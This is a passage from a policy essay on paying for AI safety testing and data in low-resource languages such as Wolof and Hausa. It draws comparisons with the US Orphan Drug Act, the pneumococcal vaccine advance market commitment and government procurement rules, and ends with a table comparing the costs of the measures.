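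The people who supply the data may not want every company to have it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days by appealing to its community. It declined to give the recordings to large technology companies and wrote a licence that requires uses of the data to benefit Māori. *SEA-Guard* is released under a licence that lets any company use the work commercially if it gives credit and shares adaptations on the same terms. Open terms make the data easier for developers to use, but contributors may then pay for products built on their unpaid or poorly paid work. A public funder could pay contributors properly and give them a say in how the data is later used, while still letting developers use it for safety.

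Free data also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. A developer must still mix it into training, check for side effects and test each release. Facebook left the translation of a reporting menu unfinished even though it was cheap, so even small remaining costs can be enough to stop work that nobody has made a priority. Free data helps most when a developer already wants to cover a language but can't justify paying for the data.

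### What drug policy offers

Medicines for rare diseases also have high fixed costs and few customers. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and more common diseases if a drug for them could not recover its costs. It gives a company a tax credit for clinical trials, originally 50% of their cost and now 25%, and exempts it from certain fees. For seven years after approving a drug, regulators may not approve the same drug from another company for the same disease.

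Companies developed about ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act, and American regulators have approved hundreds since. Better science and higher drug prices also contributed to the increase. The economist Wesley Yin (2008) found that the Act led to a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a temporary one for the rarest. A tax credit lowers the cost of research, but it doesn't create revenue where there are hardly any patients.

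Critics object that companies collect the benefits for drugs that would have been profitable anyway. Humira, for years the best-selling drug in the world, has orphan status for several rarer uses. A company can also define a narrow group of patients within a common disease to get below the patient limit. A similar rule for languages could encourage developers to claim separate benefits for dialects that the same data already covers.

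The tax credit would transfer easily to safety data, though a developer with no taxable profit would gain nothing unless the government paid the credit in cash. Yin's result suggests that the credit would help Hausa more than Wolof. Exclusivity would transfer badly, because insurers may pay very high prices for the only treatment for a disease, but chatbot users rarely pay extra for safety in their language. Letting only one company make its model safe in Wolof would also harm Wolof speakers who use other companies' models.

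Donors have taken a different approach with vaccines, promising to pay for results. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers received $7 per dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses they agreed to supply, and had to sell the rest to poor countries for no more than $3.50. Donors paid the extra only if a vaccine met an agreed standard and countries ordered it.

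Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who helped develop the idea, reported in 2020 that the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They acknowledged that a single programme has no proper comparison group. Médecins Sans Frontières and other critics argued that most of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which had already developed their vaccines, and that the price was still too high. Defenders reply that the promise led the companies to build factories to supply poor countries sooner.

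A fund for languages could pay any developer whose model passed a private safety test in a listed language. In the earlier example of a minimum standard, reaching the equivalent of 2,000 local examples reduced the developer's profit by $17,900. A $20,000 reward would more than offset that. Offering it to five developers in each of 100 languages would cost at most $10 million, and less if some models failed.

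The closest similarity to pneumococcal vaccines is that much of the technology for safer models already exists, so the payment would mainly speed up its use. It would also reward some developers for models that already pass the tests because their English safety training carries over to other languages. Testing current models first and paying only for improvement would reduce this waste, but it would also penalise developers who had acted early.

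A model's safety is also harder to verify than a dose of vaccine. A vaccine stays the same after approval, while a developer may replace a model within months. The fund would need to pay in instalments and test each new version, and developers would need to trust that the fund would still exist in a few years.

### Governments as customers

A government can also ask for safety in local languages when it buys AI for its own services. Suppose Senegal's health ministry offers $1 million for an advice service in French and Wolof. Covering four modalities in one language costs about $42,500 in the cheaper version of the 50-language budget, or just over 4% of the contract. The contract would give a supplier a good reason to cover Wolof, even if it would never have done so for its ordinary users.

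The contract could have native speakers write 500 harmful prompts that the supplier never sees, and set a maximum unsafe response rate of 5%. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass more than 99% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% only about 1%. The contract should also limit how often the model refuses harmless requests. The buyer could retest the model after each major update and withhold part of the payment until it passes, so that the supplier doesn't treat the first test as a formality.

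No government appears to have published a contract that requires an AI system to reach a tested level of safety in a local language. The nearest precedents are partial. Public bodies in Wales have duties based on the principle that they should treat Welsh no less favourably than English, which gives them a reason to ask for chatbots that work in both. A European group of public buyers has published model clauses for AI contracts, last updated in 2025, on matters such as accuracy and testing. A buyer could add numerical requirements for each language to these clauses.

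Purchasing rules can fail, as they have with accessibility in the United States. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and suppliers commonly report their own compliance on a standard form. A government review in 2023 found that fewer than 30% of the agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standard. Suppliers' own reports about Wolof would probably be no more reliable if nobody at the ministry tested the product.

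AILuminate is meant to inform purchasers, but its grades wouldn't be enough for a health service. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, while every model tested did worse against adversarial prompts. AILuminate also covers only single questions, not the long conversations a worried parent might have.

A purchasing rule may protect only the buyer's users. The supplier could add a Wolof guard model to the ministry's service and leave its public chatbot unchanged. To prevent this, the ministry could require the supplier to improve the underlying model or publish the safety data. But one small country may have too little bargaining power to insist on this. Several West African governments buying together would have more, and could split the cost of tests in languages their countries share.

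Governments can also misuse this power. A ministry that defines harm could classify criticism of its own policies as harmful, as China's national standard does with forbidden political content. Publishing the harm policy and letting outside speakers of the language review it would make such misuse harder.

### Comparing the measures

The costs below use the invented figures from the earlier examples, and the speeds are rough estimates.

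| Measure | Cost to the public | Speed | Reach in the smallest languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy per example | About $70,000 in the 1/5,000 language | Months | Poor unless it covers most of the price |
| Grant for fixed costs | About $17,500 in the same language | Months | Good |
| Shared training data | About $20,700 for 5,000 AI-written examples | About a year | Good if funders choose them |
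| Shared test on AILuminate's scale | About $92,000 per language | One to two years or more | Poor so far |
| Tax credit | Depends on how much developers claim | Years | Poor |
| Payment for passing a test | Up to $100,000 per language for five developers | One to two years | Good if the fund lists them |
| Government purchasing | Higher contract prices | At the next contract | Only where a public body buys services in them |

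Payments for results and purchasing rules both need a private test that native speakers trust, and most languages don't have one. A test of 500 prompts would cost about $21,500 at the budget's rates, including fixed costs, so a public funder could start with small tests instead of waiting for one as large as AILuminate. For languages in which models barely work, the funder may do more good by first paying for ordinary text and speech data.
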